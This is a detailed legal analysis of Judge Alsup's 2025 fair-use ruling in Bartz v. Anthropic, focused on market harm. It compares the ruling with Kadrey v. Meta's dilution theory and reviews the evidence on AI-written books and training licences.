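# Judge William Alsup's ruling on market harm in Bartz v. Anthropic: competing works and training licences

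## The case, the fair-use test and the question of market harm

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is a US copyright case about books that the AI company Anthropic copied to train the language models behind its chatbot, Claude. On 23 June 2025 William Alsup, a federal trial judge in northern California, ruled that the training was fair use. Fair use is a defence in section 107 of the US Copyright Act that allows some copying without permission, and one part of the test is the copying's effect on the market for the original. The authors who sued alleged that AI-written works would compete with their books and that they would lose fees for training licences, which are paid permissions to copy works for training AI models. Alsup assumed that both losses were real but held that neither counts as market harm under copyright law.

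### The authors and the copies

Anthropic copied four of Andrea Bartz's novels, including *The Lost Night* and *We Were Never Here*. It also copied two non-fiction books by Charles Graeber, including *The Good Nurse*, and three by Kirk Wallace Johnson, including *The Feather Thief*. The three writers sued in August 2024 and proposed to represent a class of other authors. Two companies that Bartz and Johnson had set up to market their work joined the suit later.

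Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. From 2024, it bought millions of print books, often second-hand, and had contractors cut off the bindings, scan the pages and discard the paper. It put all the digital copies in a central library that it meant to keep forever.

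Engineers chose sets of books from this library to train a particular model and copied each book in four ways. They first made a working copy for the training set, then a cleaned copy without page numbers, headers and other repeated text. They turned the cleaned copy into tokens, which are numbers that stand for short sequences of characters, and copied the tokenized version repeatedly while training the model on statistical relationships between fragments of text. The fourth copy is disputed. The plaintiffs argued that the finished model itself held compressed copies of the books and could have recited them almost word for word, and Alsup assumed this was true.

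This did not defeat Anthropic's fair-use defence, because the copies stayed inside the company. Software between the model and its users filtered what they typed and what they got back, and the authors never alleged that Claude had given anyone an infringing copy of their books. On market harm, that omission is probably the most important fact in the case, because it left them to argue that training harms authors even when no reader receives a copy.

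Alsup treated the training copies and the library copies as separate uses that each needed their own justification, and he held that fair use did not excuse the pirated library copies.

### Four factors and no scorecard

Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors that a court must consider when deciding whether a use is fair. The first is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. A use with a new purpose or character is "transformative", which favours fair use. The second is the nature of the copyrighted work. Novels get more protection than factual books, and unpublished works get more than published ones. The third is how much the copier took and whether that amount was reasonable for the purpose. The fourth is the effect of the use on the "potential market for or value of the copyrighted work".

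The leading authority on how to combine the four fair-use factors is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc* (1994), in which Justice David Souter wrote that courts must explore all four and weigh the results together in light of the purposes of copyright. A party therefore doesn't win simply because three of the four favour it. The House report on the 1976 Act, reprinted in WashU's *17 U.S.C. § 107 (Fair Use)*, likewise calls the criteria "in no case definitive or determinative". The weights also depend on one another. The more transformative a use is, the less the other factors count against it, and the importance of market harm varies with both the amount of harm and the strength of the case on the other factors. So when a judge finds a use very transformative, as Alsup did, the market argument becomes harder for the copyright owner before the judge reaches it.

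### Which losses count

The fourth factor concerns a use's effect on the potential market for a work or on its value. *Fair Use Factor Four* (2024), an article in the Copyright Society's journal, opens with the difference between the two. Because the statute joins them with "or", one could argue that a work can lose value without an identifiable lost sale. Alsup did not take up that possibility for the training copies and considered only market effects: displaced copies, competing works, and a market for licences.

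The word "potential" widens the inquiry in two ways. First, a court considers both the sales the owner has already lost because of this defendant and what would happen if similar conduct became "unrestricted and widespread", a phrase the U.S. Supreme Court adopted in *Campbell*. Without that rule, almost any single act of copying would look harmless. Alsup used it to answer Anthropic's argument that, for the pirated library copies, one forgone book sale was too small to consider. Second, the court considers markets the owner has not yet entered. A novelist who has never sold the film rights still has a potential market for a film. An important limit in this area is that potential markets for derivative works, such as films and translations, include only those that creators "would in general develop or license others to develop".

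Even a large and certain loss may fall outside the fourth factor if it is not "cognizable", meaning a loss that the law counts. *Campbell* is the standard illustration. The rap group 2 Live Crew had released a rude parody of Roy Orbison's ballad "Oh, Pretty Woman" after the music publisher refused permission, and had sold nearly a quarter of a million copies before the publisher sued. Souter compared a deadly parody to a scathing theatre review, and wrote that criticism merely "suppresses" demand whereas infringement "usurps" it. A savage review may empty the seats and lose the producer money, but copyright offers no remedy because no one reads the review as a replacement for the play. If someone instead films the play and sells the recording, the producer might lose far fewer ticket sales, but those losses count because the buyers got the play itself from somebody who had no right to sell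 it.

The two cases differ in how the money is lost, regardless of the amount. The kind of loss that counts is usually called substitution, which happens when people take the copy, or something that contains the original's protected expression, in place of the original.

Souter's further reason for leaving parody out was that authors seldom license people to mock them, so there is no licensing market for mockery that a parodist could damage. Unlike the point about the theatre review, this reason depends on how authors behave, so it might not hold for some other use.

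The Supreme Court sent 2 Live Crew's case back instead of giving the group a final victory. Their song was rap as well as parody, and the publisher might well have licensed an ordinary rap version of the ballad. Neither side had submitted evidence about harm to that market, and a defendant, who has to prove fair use, cannot win without a trial when that evidence is missing. The song's transformative purpose helped the group a good deal but did not settle the fourth factor.

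### How the first factor bears on the fourth

Alsup opened his discussion of market harm by quoting the U.S. Supreme Court's *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023). In 1984 the photographer Lynn Goldsmith licensed a portrait of the musician Prince to *Vanity Fair* for $400, as a reference for an illustration by Andy Warhol. Warhol made a series of images from the portrait. In 2016 his foundation licensed one of them to the publisher Condé Nast for $10,000, for the cover of a magazine commemorating Prince. Goldsmith sold photographs to magazines for that sort of coverage. The justices held that the two uses shared substantially the same purpose and that the first fair-use factor favoured her.

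Alsup borrowed the sentence from a footnote on how the two factors fit together. Under the first, a court considers whether the original and the later use have "substitutable purposes"; under the fourth, it looks for "actual or potential market substitution". Alsup added three words in brackets, so that in his version the first factor concerns whether the two "in principle could" have such purposes. This sharpens the footnote's distinction between whether two uses are of a kind that could replace each other, which the first factor covers, and whether one does or would take the other's customers, which the fourth covers.

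The factors therefore tend to favour the same side, because a use with a very different purpose is less likely to take customers from the original. The U.S. Supreme Court added that the link is not absolute. It gave the example of classroom copies, which might satisfy demand for a book even though the first factor may favour the teacher. On this account, a finding that training is transformative makes substitution less likely but does not rule it out, so a judge still has to examine market harm.

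The *Warhol* footnote gives less support to the idea that substitution is the *only* harm that counts than its prominence in Alsup's order might suggest. The justices had only the first factor before them, so their comments on the fourth were explanatory and not part of the holding. *Campbell* gives stronger support, because the Court did rule on the fourth factor there, and Souter wrote that the only relevant harm to derivative markets was the harm of market substitution. But he was writing about parody, and about harm that comes from criticism.

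In neither *Campbell* nor *Warhol* did the Court have to decide how fair use applies when a defendant copies a work in private and later produces a competing work that contains none of its protected expression. 2 Live Crew's song contained Orbison's first line and opening bass riff, and Warhol's image contained Goldsmith's photograph, so both possible substitutes included some of the original. Justice Anthony Kennedy came closest to the question in a separate opinion in *Campbell*, when he remarked that creative works can compete with other creative works for the same market. But he was explaining why a parody has to be an independent creation, and had no reason to consider copying that the public never sees.

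It is also unclear how a judge should decide whether one work is a substitute for another. In an essay for the *Yale Law Journal Forum*, Sprigman argues that the key question after *Warhol* is whether the defendant's work is likely to compete with the plaintiff's for a particular use. He thinks copyright law gives judges no guidance on that question, so they will rely on intuition unless they borrow the methods antitrust lawyers use to define markets. Those methods would help judges measure competition, but would not settle whether competition from a work that contains nothing from the plaintiff's work should count.

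### Why Alsup assumed that the harms were real

Anthropic asked for summary judgment, a decision without trial, before Alsup had decided whether the case could go ahead as a class action. Because fair use is a defence, the company would have had to prove it at trial too. At summary judgment, it also had to show that it should win on the undisputed facts, with disputed facts and inferences taken in the authors' favour, so weak evidence counted against it. Alsup noted, with some irritation, that Anthropic had produced a spreadsheet showing which data went into which models and had then clawed it back.

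The authors argued that training would lead to an explosion of competing works, and Alsup assumed that it would. They also argued that a market for training licences was emerging. Anthropic replied that negotiating with so many owners would cost more than any benefit, and that it would sooner stop dealing with them or stop developing the technology. Alsup found that the evidence could support either account, so he had to accept the authors' version, that a market could develop.

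Either side could misread these assumptions as findings. Alsup left open whether AI-written novels had taken any readers from Bartz, and held that the answer made no legal difference. 2 Live Crew had failed to get summary judgment because of an open question about harm to a market that counted under the fourth factor. Anthropic faced open questions about two markets, so it could win at this stage only if the fourth factor excluded those kinds of harm.

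The ruling is bolder than a finding of weak evidence would have been, because on Alsup's reasoning, better proof of the same two losses would not help later authors. If he had found only that the authors failed to prove lost sales, others could have sued with better evidence.

### The result on the training copies

Alsup found that three of the four factors favoured Anthropic. On the first, he called the training "quintessentially transformative", since the company used books to build a system that generates new text, a very different use from reading them. The second factor favoured the authors, because their books were expressive and he accepted that Anthropic had picked them for the quality of the writing. On the third, he held that copying whole books was reasonable because a model needs so much text and none of the authors' text reached the public. The fourth favoured Anthropic because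 the training copies did not displace demand for the books, "or not in the way that counts under the Copyright Act".

Weighing the fair-use factors together, Judge Alsup held that the training was fair use. The U.S. Copyright Office's index of fair-use decisions lists the overall outcome as a "Mixed Result" (*Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, 2025) because he held that the pirated library copies were not fair use.

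Alsup's finding on the fourth factor, market harm, depends on his rejection of two arguments. He held that competition from AI-written works is no more a copyright harm than competition from schoolchildren who have learned to write well. He also held that even if a market for training licences would develop, the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to exploit it.

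## Competition from works written with AI

Alsup rejected the authors' claim about competing works in one short paragraph. His argument has four steps:

1. Training will lead to an explosion of works that compete with the authors' books. He assumed that this was true.
2. Those works contain none of the authors' protected expression.
3. The Copyright Act does not exist "to protect authors against competition". He cited *Sega v. Accolade*, a 1992 decision of the federal appeals court whose rulings bind him.
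4. Training a model is no different, for this purpose, from teaching schoolchildren to write well.

Alsup had in mind competition from other accounts of the same real events and from other compelling fiction. For instance, somebody could use Claude to write a new account of the theft in Johnson's *The Feather Thief* and take some of Johnson's readers without copying a line. Copyright doesn't protect facts, ideas or genres, so Alsup's argument had a strong starting point.

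### Works that copy nothing

The authors never alleged that Claude's output copied their books, so it was safe to say in this case that competing works contain no protected expression. It is less safe to say this of AI-written books in general. In *Fairness and Fair Use* (2024), the legal scholar Matthew Sag argued that models mostly learn abstract patterns that nobody owns, but he described exceptions. A famous character appears so often in the training data that a model learns the character's fixed traits, which copyright may protect. Sag also got ChatGPT to outline a sequel to Ian McEwan's novel *Saturday*, and thought he could have expanded the outline into a book. Such a sequel might infringe even if every sentence were new, though Sag responded that a determined user can also infringe with a typewriter.

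There is also some evidence that the best-selling AI books draw on existing ones. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for phrases of five or more words that occur in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. Such phrases made up 45.0% of the text in the 50 top-earning books with substantial AI text, 37.7% in the 50 top-earning books with none, and 19.1% in award-winning fiction. But a phrase like "stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water" is probably too short for copyright to protect, and the researchers said their measure cannot establish that any particular title was copied.

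If an AI-written book contains a copyright owner's protected expression, the owner can make the ordinary argument that the book substitutes for the original, and doesn't need a new theory of market harm. The hard cases involve AI-written books that contain no protected expression.

### Does *Sega* carry over to books?

Accolade, a video game maker, copied code belonging to Sega, a console manufacturer, and took it apart to learn how to make games that would run on Sega's console. The appeals court held that Accolade's fair-use defence would probably succeed. Accolade had copied some expressive code, but only to reach the functional parts, which copyright does not protect. Its games then competed with Sega's, and the court treated that competition as legitimate.

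Accolade's copying resembled Anthropic's AI training. Both companies copied whole works in private and used what they learned to make a different product, and both exposed the owners of those works to new competition.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, rejected the comparison in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a similar suit against the maker of the Llama models. He reasoned that Accolade's games did not benefit from the creative expression in Sega's code, whereas a language model writes better because it has trained on expressive prose. When Meta described training as collecting statistics about word order, word choice and syntax, Chhabria replied that people use word order, word choice and syntax to express their ideas. He contrasted training with Google Books, a search tool that would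 work just as well if its books were full of gibberish.

Alsup's own account of the facts supports this objection. He accepted that Anthropic valued the books for their creative expression and wanted "good writing" of the kind "an editor would approve of". Yet his paragraph on competition cited *Sega* without mentioning this difference between the cases.

The best defence of Alsup on this point comes from Sag, who calls a use "non-expressive" if the original expression does not reach a new audience. Under that definition, the developer's reason for wanting the text doesn't matter. Training on a novel is like taking apart a video game's code, even if the model then writes fiction that readers cannot tell from a human's. Sag would add that a model mostly learns technique from good prose, and copyright does not stop one writer from learning another's technique.

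*Sega* therefore settles less than Alsup's citation suggests. It shows that a defendant may sometimes copy a whole work and then compete with its owner, but not whether that holds when the copied work's expression makes the rival product good. Extending it to AI training may well be right, but a judge who does so is making a new decision and should give reasons for it.

### The schoolchildren

Chhabria called Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren an "inapt analogy". He wrote that one person can use a model to generate countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the time and creativity otherwise needed. The Authors Guild, a professional organisation for American writers, welcomed this reply and complained that Alsup had "erroneously accepted" a comparison between training models and teaching humans.

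Chhabria is plainly right about scale, but scale alone does not answer Alsup, whose comparison is about the kind of loss. If a novel that copies nothing does its rivals no harm that copyright law recognises, it is hard to see why a million such novels would. Chhabria also needs to show that each novel does a little harm of that kind.

The other obvious difference between children and models is copying. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) write in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* that "Humans read; AI systems copy". A thousand people who read Barbara Cartland's romances and then write their own don't need a fair-use defence, because they have copied nothing. Anthropic needs one because it copied books to train its models.

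This explains why a court must examine training, but it does not obviously change which losses the court should count. Suppose a teacher photocopies a novel for a writing class. Any sales of the novel that the copies replaced would count, but it would be strange to add sales the novel lost years later to books the pupils wrote.

The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) made a similar point in September, in a statement supporting OpenAI's fair-use defence in a New York lawsuit. As Sag recounts, the department's example was Joan Didion, who typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked. If later competition were a harm caused by the copying, Didion would have owed Hemingway money whenever she published a book. The example is a good answer to the argument that copying causes the harm, but it doesn't answer the argument about the scale of AI output, because Didion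 could write only a limited number of books.

### Chhabria's theory of market dilution

Chhabria's central claim was that "indirect substitution is still substitution". When someone buys a romance written by a model instead of one written by a person, the model's book has replaced the person's, whereas a harsh review does not replace the book it criticizes. He also appealed to the purpose of copyright, which is to preserve the incentive to write. An author who loses half her sales has less reason to write another novel, whether or not the competing books copied hers.

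In Chhabria's view, the law has usually ignored indirect substitution because the losses were small. One similar novel takes few sales from another, and the fourth factor concerns substantial effects. A model that can produce millions of books makes the same kind of loss large enough to matter. This argument is better than his remark about schoolchildren on its own.

The weakness in Chhabria's argument is its first step, that sales lost to non-infringing works can decide the fourth factor. He had no earlier case in which they had done so, and relied on the principle that fair use should adapt to new technology. Neither *Campbell* nor *Warhol* settles the point.

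He thought some books were more exposed than others. He expected little effect on Agatha Christie, whose readers want books by her in particular, but thought a flood of AI-written mysteries might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. Typical romance and spy novels seemed vulnerable to him, as did gardening guides and lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson. He thought news might suffer more than novels because readers mainly want it to be clear and accurate. He found memoirs harder to judge because people read them for who wrote them.

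Chhabria also said that a court should compare a world in which developers train models on copyrighted books with one in which they train models without them. A model trained only on books whose copyright has expired might still flood the market with novels, and a court could not blame the copying for that part of the competition. He presumed that such a model would write noticeably worse.

### Why Meta still won

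Thirteen authors, most of them well-known fiction writers, had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training Llama on them. They argued mainly that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books and that Meta had cost them licence fees. Chhabria rejected both arguments. Even with prompts designed to extract the text, neither side's expert got more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book out of Llama.

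The authors did not mention dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment. One of their experts briefly discussed reports that AI-written books were flooding Amazon. Meta's expert testified that releasing Llama 3 had no discernible effect on the authors' sales in the short period afterwards.

Chhabria found that the authors had not shown that Llama could write such books, or that the AI books on Amazon competed with theirs. They had no figures on lost sales and no evidence about how much worse a model would be without copyrighted training data. He granted Meta summary judgment but predicted that authors with better evidence would often win.

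Authors who sue later will need evidence of lost sales to non-infringing works if a court follows Chhabria, but that evidence won't help them under Alsup's rule. Chhabria did not need his discussion of dilution to rule for Meta, so lawyers class it as dicta, which other judges may follow or ignore. According to Sag, the Justice Department stressed that Chhabria wrote it "without the benefit of briefing".

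### Other views of dilution

The Copyright Office had taken the theory seriously before Chhabria did, in a pre-publication version of a report on AI training released in May 2025. Chakrabarty and colleagues quote the report's main passage on dilution. The Office admitted that it was entering "uncharted territory" but argued that the wording of the fourth factor is broad enough to include dilution. It said that models can produce text so fast, and in such volume, that authors face more competition for sales and readers have more trouble finding their books. It used romance novels as its example, and added that material in the style of a copied work can also cause harm.

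Writers' groups have since adopted the theory. In a suit over Ross Intelligence's AI legal-research tool, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity listed dilution as a market harm alongside direct substitution and damage to licensing.

Critics object that the theory protects authors from competition that copyright has always allowed. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article, calls the theory new and untested, and criticises the Office for finding harm in works that merely share a genre with the originals. Sag reports that the Justice Department agreed. It called the Office's reasoning "threadbare" and relied on the legal scholar Edward Lee's argument that a genre is an idea nobody can own.

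Some of the opposition comes from groups with no AI products to defend. Authors Alliance, which represents writers who favour wide access to their work, wrote in *Markets Markets Markets (Value!)* (2026) that competition, "even automated competition", is not the same as substitution that copyright recognises. Its earlier post, *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025), said that AI so far seemed to enhance human research and creation more than replace them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group, rejected dilution in a brief in the music publishers' case against Anthropic and described AI tools as engines for human expression. That description matters because a person who drafts a novel with Claude may be an author too.

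The industry takes the same position. OpenAI (2026) told the New York court that the law does not recognise dilution as a harm. In a brief in another training case, CCIA, AI Progress & NetChoice (2026) argued that the Copyright Act exists to promote progress, not protectionism.

Sag's position lies between Alsup's and Chhabria's. Chhabria cited Sag's 2024 article as arguing that a model's output matters only if it infringes. In his *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), filed in support of neither side, Sag still rejects dilution, which he describes as a set of "speculative collective harms" that individual rights are poorly suited to address. But he accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count in appropriate circumstances.

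The objection about individual rights is serious, because a copyright owner sues over the copying of her own book. If Anthropic had left one romance novel out of millions of books, Claude would presumably write romances just as well, and the novel's author would face the same competition. Chhabria's best reply is the rule about widespread conduct, though it was not designed for a loss that depends on copying other people's books.

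### Do AI books take sales from human ones?

Alsup's assumption about an explosion of new works has held up well. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) reports that monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from roughly 100,000 in 2020–22 to over 300,000 by late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel, the economists whose work it summarises, ran AI-detection software on more than 50,000 titles for *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026). The share with detected AI text rose from about zero in 2022 to more than 60% during 2025.

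More books do not necessarily mean fewer sales for human authors. Most of the AI books attracted very few reader ratings, and Reimers and Waldfogel concluded that AI had not displaced authors who were active before language models arrived. In a retitled version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), they make the narrower claim that those authors have released more books while their output without AI has stayed stable. This evidence covers how much authors publish, but they could publish more and still earn less.

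Evidence on earnings is worse for human authors. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues matched 14,419 self-published genre novels to daily Amazon sales through June 2026, using data from a large publisher. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the titles but 12.1% of launch-period sales. But their share of quarterly sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026.

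The researchers also found that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold. That comparison overstates the problem because the sample includes only books released since January 2023. The early quarters therefore contain only new releases, while the later ones include many older books whose sales have faded. Revenue per book would probably have fallen somewhat even without AI.

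A better comparison uses revenue from each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, average revenue for books with no detected AI text fell in seven of eight genre groups. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common. Revenue per book in that group rose by 35%. This pattern fits dilution, but the researchers describe their comparisons as associational, and genres differ in many other ways.

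Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested in a blind experiment whether readers would choose AI text. Graduate-level creative writers and AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Twenty-eight of these writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages. In one condition, the models had only instructions and sample passages. In the other, the researchers gave a model extra training, called fine-tuning, on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table gives odds ratios, where a figure above 1 means that readers favoured the AI text.

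| Readers and AI condition | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained writers, instructions only | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| General readers, instructions only | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| Trained writers, fine-tuned model | 8.16 | 1.87 |
| General readers, fine-tuned model | 16.65 | 5.42 |

These results cast some doubt on Chhabria's guess that famous authors are safe, since fine-tuned models imitated distinctive styles very well. But the human passages were also imitations, so the experiment shows only that AI can beat hired imitators, not Margaret Atwood herself. Readers also did not know which passages came from AI, and they were not spending their own money on a full-length book.

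None of this research isolates the contribution of copyrighted training data. A court that adopted Chhabria's theory would still need to know how much weaker the competition would be if developers had trained on other text, and that is probably the hardest part of the case to prove.

### One romance reader under three rules

Suppose a reader is choosing between two new romance novels. One is by a little-known author whose earlier novels Anthropic used for training. Somebody drafted the other with Claude, and it uses familiar romance plots but no protected text. The reader buys the second book and would otherwise have bought the first.

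Under Alsup's rule, the little-known author has lost a sale but suffered no harm that counts under copyright law. This would still be true if a million readers did the same and she could prove every lost sale.

Chhabria would call the purchase indirect substitution. One lost sale would not be enough, so the author would need evidence that Claude had substantially reduced her sales and would not have done so without training on copyrighted books. She would have a better chance than a famous novelist with loyal readers. But if Anthropic had never copied her books, she would have no claim, even if she lost just as many sales, because competition without copying is not infringement. This is awkward for a theory based on the incentive to write, because she would lose the same incentive whether or not Anthropic had copied her books.

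Sag's approach would probably exclude the purchase too if the author could show only that Claude had made romances more plentiful. His exception for indirect expressive substitution presumably requires a closer connection between her writing and the book that replaced it. The clearest candidate is a model fine-tuned on her novels to supply her readers with more books in her voice. In 2024 Sag doubted that such narrow training would always qualify as non-expressive, and Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that it should not be fair use when the aim is to emulate the author. Anthropic trained Claude on millions of books by different writers, so this exception would be unlikely to help Bartz, Graeber or Johnson.

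## Lost fees for training licences

The authors' second claim was that Anthropic harmed them as soon as it trained on their books without paying, because a market for training licences was emerging and they had lost their share of it. This claim did not depend on anything Claude writes. If lost licence fees count as market harm, an author needs to show only that somebody would have paid for a licence, even if she lost no readers.

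Alsup assumed that a market for training licences could develop, despite Anthropic's objection about the cost of dealing with so many copyright owners. He then held that the market "is not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit", and gave almost no further explanation.

### The licences Anthropic did not pursue

In his *Bartz v. Anthropic* order, Alsup wrote that Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, in February 2024 to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little "legal/practice/business slog" as possible. That spring Turvey sent "an email or two" to major publishers about training licences. Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had persisted, as another large technology company soon did with one major publisher. Turvey let the conversations lapse and bought print books in bulk instead.

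The emails prove little, though they look bad for Anthropic. 2 Live Crew also asked for a licence, and the Supreme Court did not treat the request as an admission that the group needed one. Anthropic's few early inquiries, which it soon dropped, also do not show that it could have licensed enough books.

Meta tried harder than Anthropic to license books. According to the order in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*, Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, and the company negotiated with several major publishers. It found that publishers generally did not hold the right to license books for AI training. Individual authors held that right, and no organisation licensed it on their behalf. The publishers that did hold training rights held them only for particular regions. This gives some support to Anthropic's complaint about transaction costs.

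The books still saved Anthropic money. Alsup accepted that the company could have trained its models without them by spending more on staff writers to produce good examples, engineers to improve bad ones, and electricity. In principle, it could have shared that saving with the authors. But it needed hundreds of thousands of books for each model, even if it relied mostly on other text, so each book saved it very little, perhaps less than the cost of finding the author and negotiating a contract.

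### Why an unpaid fee may not be a loss

Suppose Johnson sets a fee of $5,000 for any use of *The Feather Thief*. A critic quotes a paragraph in a hostile review, a comedian parodies the opening chapter, and Anthropic trains a model on the whole book. If none of them pays and every unpaid fee counts as a loss, Johnson has lost $15,000. Had he set the fee at $10,000, the same three uses would count as a loss of $30,000.

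Yet reviews and parodies are standard examples of fair use. The calculation gives $5,000 for each use whether or not it is fair, so it cannot help a judge tell which uses are fair. This is the circularity problem. A lost fee counts as harm only if the owner had a right to it, which is what the fair-use inquiry is meant to decide.

The price also depends on whether the law requires permission to train. Anthropic might pay Johnson his $5,000 if it needs permission, but it has no reason to pay for permission if it doesn't. While the law is unsettled, a developer that sees an even chance of owing $5,000 might pay Johnson $2,500 to avoid that risk. That payment would reflect the developer's doubts about the law, so a judge could not safely treat it as proof that the law requires payment.

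### How earlier courts handled lost fees

Courts still count some lost licence fees, usually within the limit set by *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, which the federal appeals court in New York decided in 1994. Scientists at Texaco had photocopied journal articles for their own files. The publishers had weak evidence of lost subscriptions, but they could already collect photocopying fees through a licensing organisation, the Copyright Clearance Center. The majority counted the lost fees, but limited such losses to markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed".

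That limit excludes fees from Johnson's critic and comedian, because authors do not normally sell permission to attack or mock their books. It helps much less with AI training, because a market for training licences is likely to develop if courts require them, and much less likely otherwise. Judge Dennis Jacobs made essentially this objection in his *Texaco* dissent, arguing that the market for photocopying licences would not take shape unless courts first rejected Texaco's fair-use defence.

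The authors in *Bartz* relied on *Texaco* and three later cases. *Ringgold v. Black Entertainment Television* (1997) concerned a television comedy that used a poster of Faith Ringgold's story quilt as set decoration, for less than half a minute in total. The New York appeals court revived her claim. She had evidence that producers sought licences for this kind of use, so she did not have to show that she had lost any particular deal because of the broadcast.

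*Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) is the most helpful of these cases to the authors. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and charged businesses $500 a month to search them and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court found the service somewhat transformative but still counted Fox's lost fees as market harm. Jacobs, who had dissented in *Texaco*, wrote the opinion, so he evidently did not think that circularity rules out every claim for a lost fee.

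In *Seltzer v. Green Day* (2013), a street artist sued Green Day for using an altered version of his drawing in a video backdrop at its concerts. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind Alsup, found fair use. Alsup cited the case as a contrast, because the artist had no evidence that anybody was likely to pay for a use like the band's.

### Did Alsup assume that training is fair?

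Alsup briefly distinguished the three New York cases. In each, he wrote, the defendant had used a right that the law reserved to the owner, and the owner was already selling that right or was likely to be able to sell it.

Only the first half of this can separate those cases from *Bartz*. Alsup assumed that a market for training licences could develop, which puts the authors in much the same position as Ringgold. The difference therefore depends on whether the law gave them the right to charge for training. The Copyright Act gives authors the exclusive right to copy their books, and Anthropic copied them, so the authors have the right to charge for that copying unless fair use takes it away.

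Alsup's wording makes the difficulty worse because, read literally, it assumes his conclusion. He wrote that the earlier cases did not involve "fair uses for which a copyright owner cannot rightly expect to control". This would mean that the lost fees don't count because training is fair, but he was considering the fees to decide whether training is fair.

Replacing "fair" with "transformative" would fix most of the problem with Alsup's argument. He had already found, on separate grounds, that training had a very different purpose from reading. He could have relied on *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), in which a publisher printed small images of concert posters in an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead after licence talks failed. The New York appeals court held that the posters' owner could not claim lost fees for a transformative use. It added that a publisher's willingness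 to pay for images does not prevent it from relying on fair use, which would also answer an objection based on Turvey's emails.

This version isn't circular, but it means the fourth factor no longer provides a separate check on the first where licences are concerned. If Alsup was wrong that training is transformative, his answer on licence fees fails too. It is also hard to see why an excluded loss should count in Anthropic's favour. Alsup had other reasons to find that the fourth factor favoured the company, mainly that no reader received a copy, but on licence fees alone the factor would have been better described as neutral.

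*TVEyes* raises a further problem, because the service was somewhat transformative and the court still counted the lost fees. Alsup needed to explain how transformative a use must be before the owner loses any claim to a fee. He might have pointed out that TVEyes showed Fox's programmes to its customers, just as Texaco's scientists read the articles and television viewers saw the quilt, whereas Anthropic's training copies reached nobody. That difference would have made his ruling easier to defend.

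### Does it matter that people now sell training licences?

The Authors Guild objected that a market for training licences already exists. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, has stressed that the statute also protects "potential" markets. In its 2026 brief in the New York litigation against OpenAI, it argued that "robust" licensing markets exist and cited nine deals. Four involve music companies, including Universal's agreements with Stability AI and NVIDIA. Three involve news: the Associated Press and Axel Springer with OpenAI, and *The New York Times* with Amazon. One is between Getty Images and Perplexity. Only one involves a book publisher, Princeton University Press, which made a deal with a company called Cashmere.

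Other evidence on books is more limited but supports the same conclusion. Tech Policy Press' *How the Emerging Market for AI Training Data Is Eroding Big Tech's Fair-Use Defence* describes Created By Humans, a company that signs up authors and offers their books for training, individually or in batches. The article uses a deal by the publisher HarperCollins as a guide to what such rights are worth. HarperCollins reportedly offered its authors $2,500 per book for a three-year licence, half of the $5,000 total fee.

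At $5,000 a title, Meta's $100 million would have licensed about 20,000 books. A developer that needed 200,000 would owe $1 billion, roughly the annual revenue Alsup attributed to Claude. Bulk prices would presumably be much lower, particularly for obscure books whose owners have no other buyer. But the figures suggest that a working market for book licences would look more like a collective licence with small payments than like 200,000 separate deals on HarperCollins's terms.

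The Copyright Clearance Center, the organisation from the *Texaco* case, says that AI rights are now available under collective licences and that defendants will find it harder to deny that a market exists. It sells these licences, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. A 2025 law journal article, *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible*, also rejects the claim that licensing cannot work.

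Sag replies in his brief in the OpenAI litigation that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses. He also argues that deals that give a developer access to material, or help it avoid a lawsuit, do not establish a broader market for permission to train, and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible.

His second reply weakens the list of deals considerably. Getty's agreement, for instance, lets an AI search engine display photographs, which is different from a licence to copy them privately for training. A news publisher can supply a live feed that a developer could not easily get otherwise, and any company facing a lawsuit may pay to end it. A contract that combines these benefits doesn't show what the developer would have paid for permission alone.

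The third reply is less convincing for books. Books have named authors, whose publishers or agents usually know how to reach them, whereas nobody could negotiate with the author of every web page. Meta found it difficult to license books, partly because no collective organisation existed, but that seems to be changing. In any case, Alsup assumed that a market could develop, so he did not rely on licensing being impossible.

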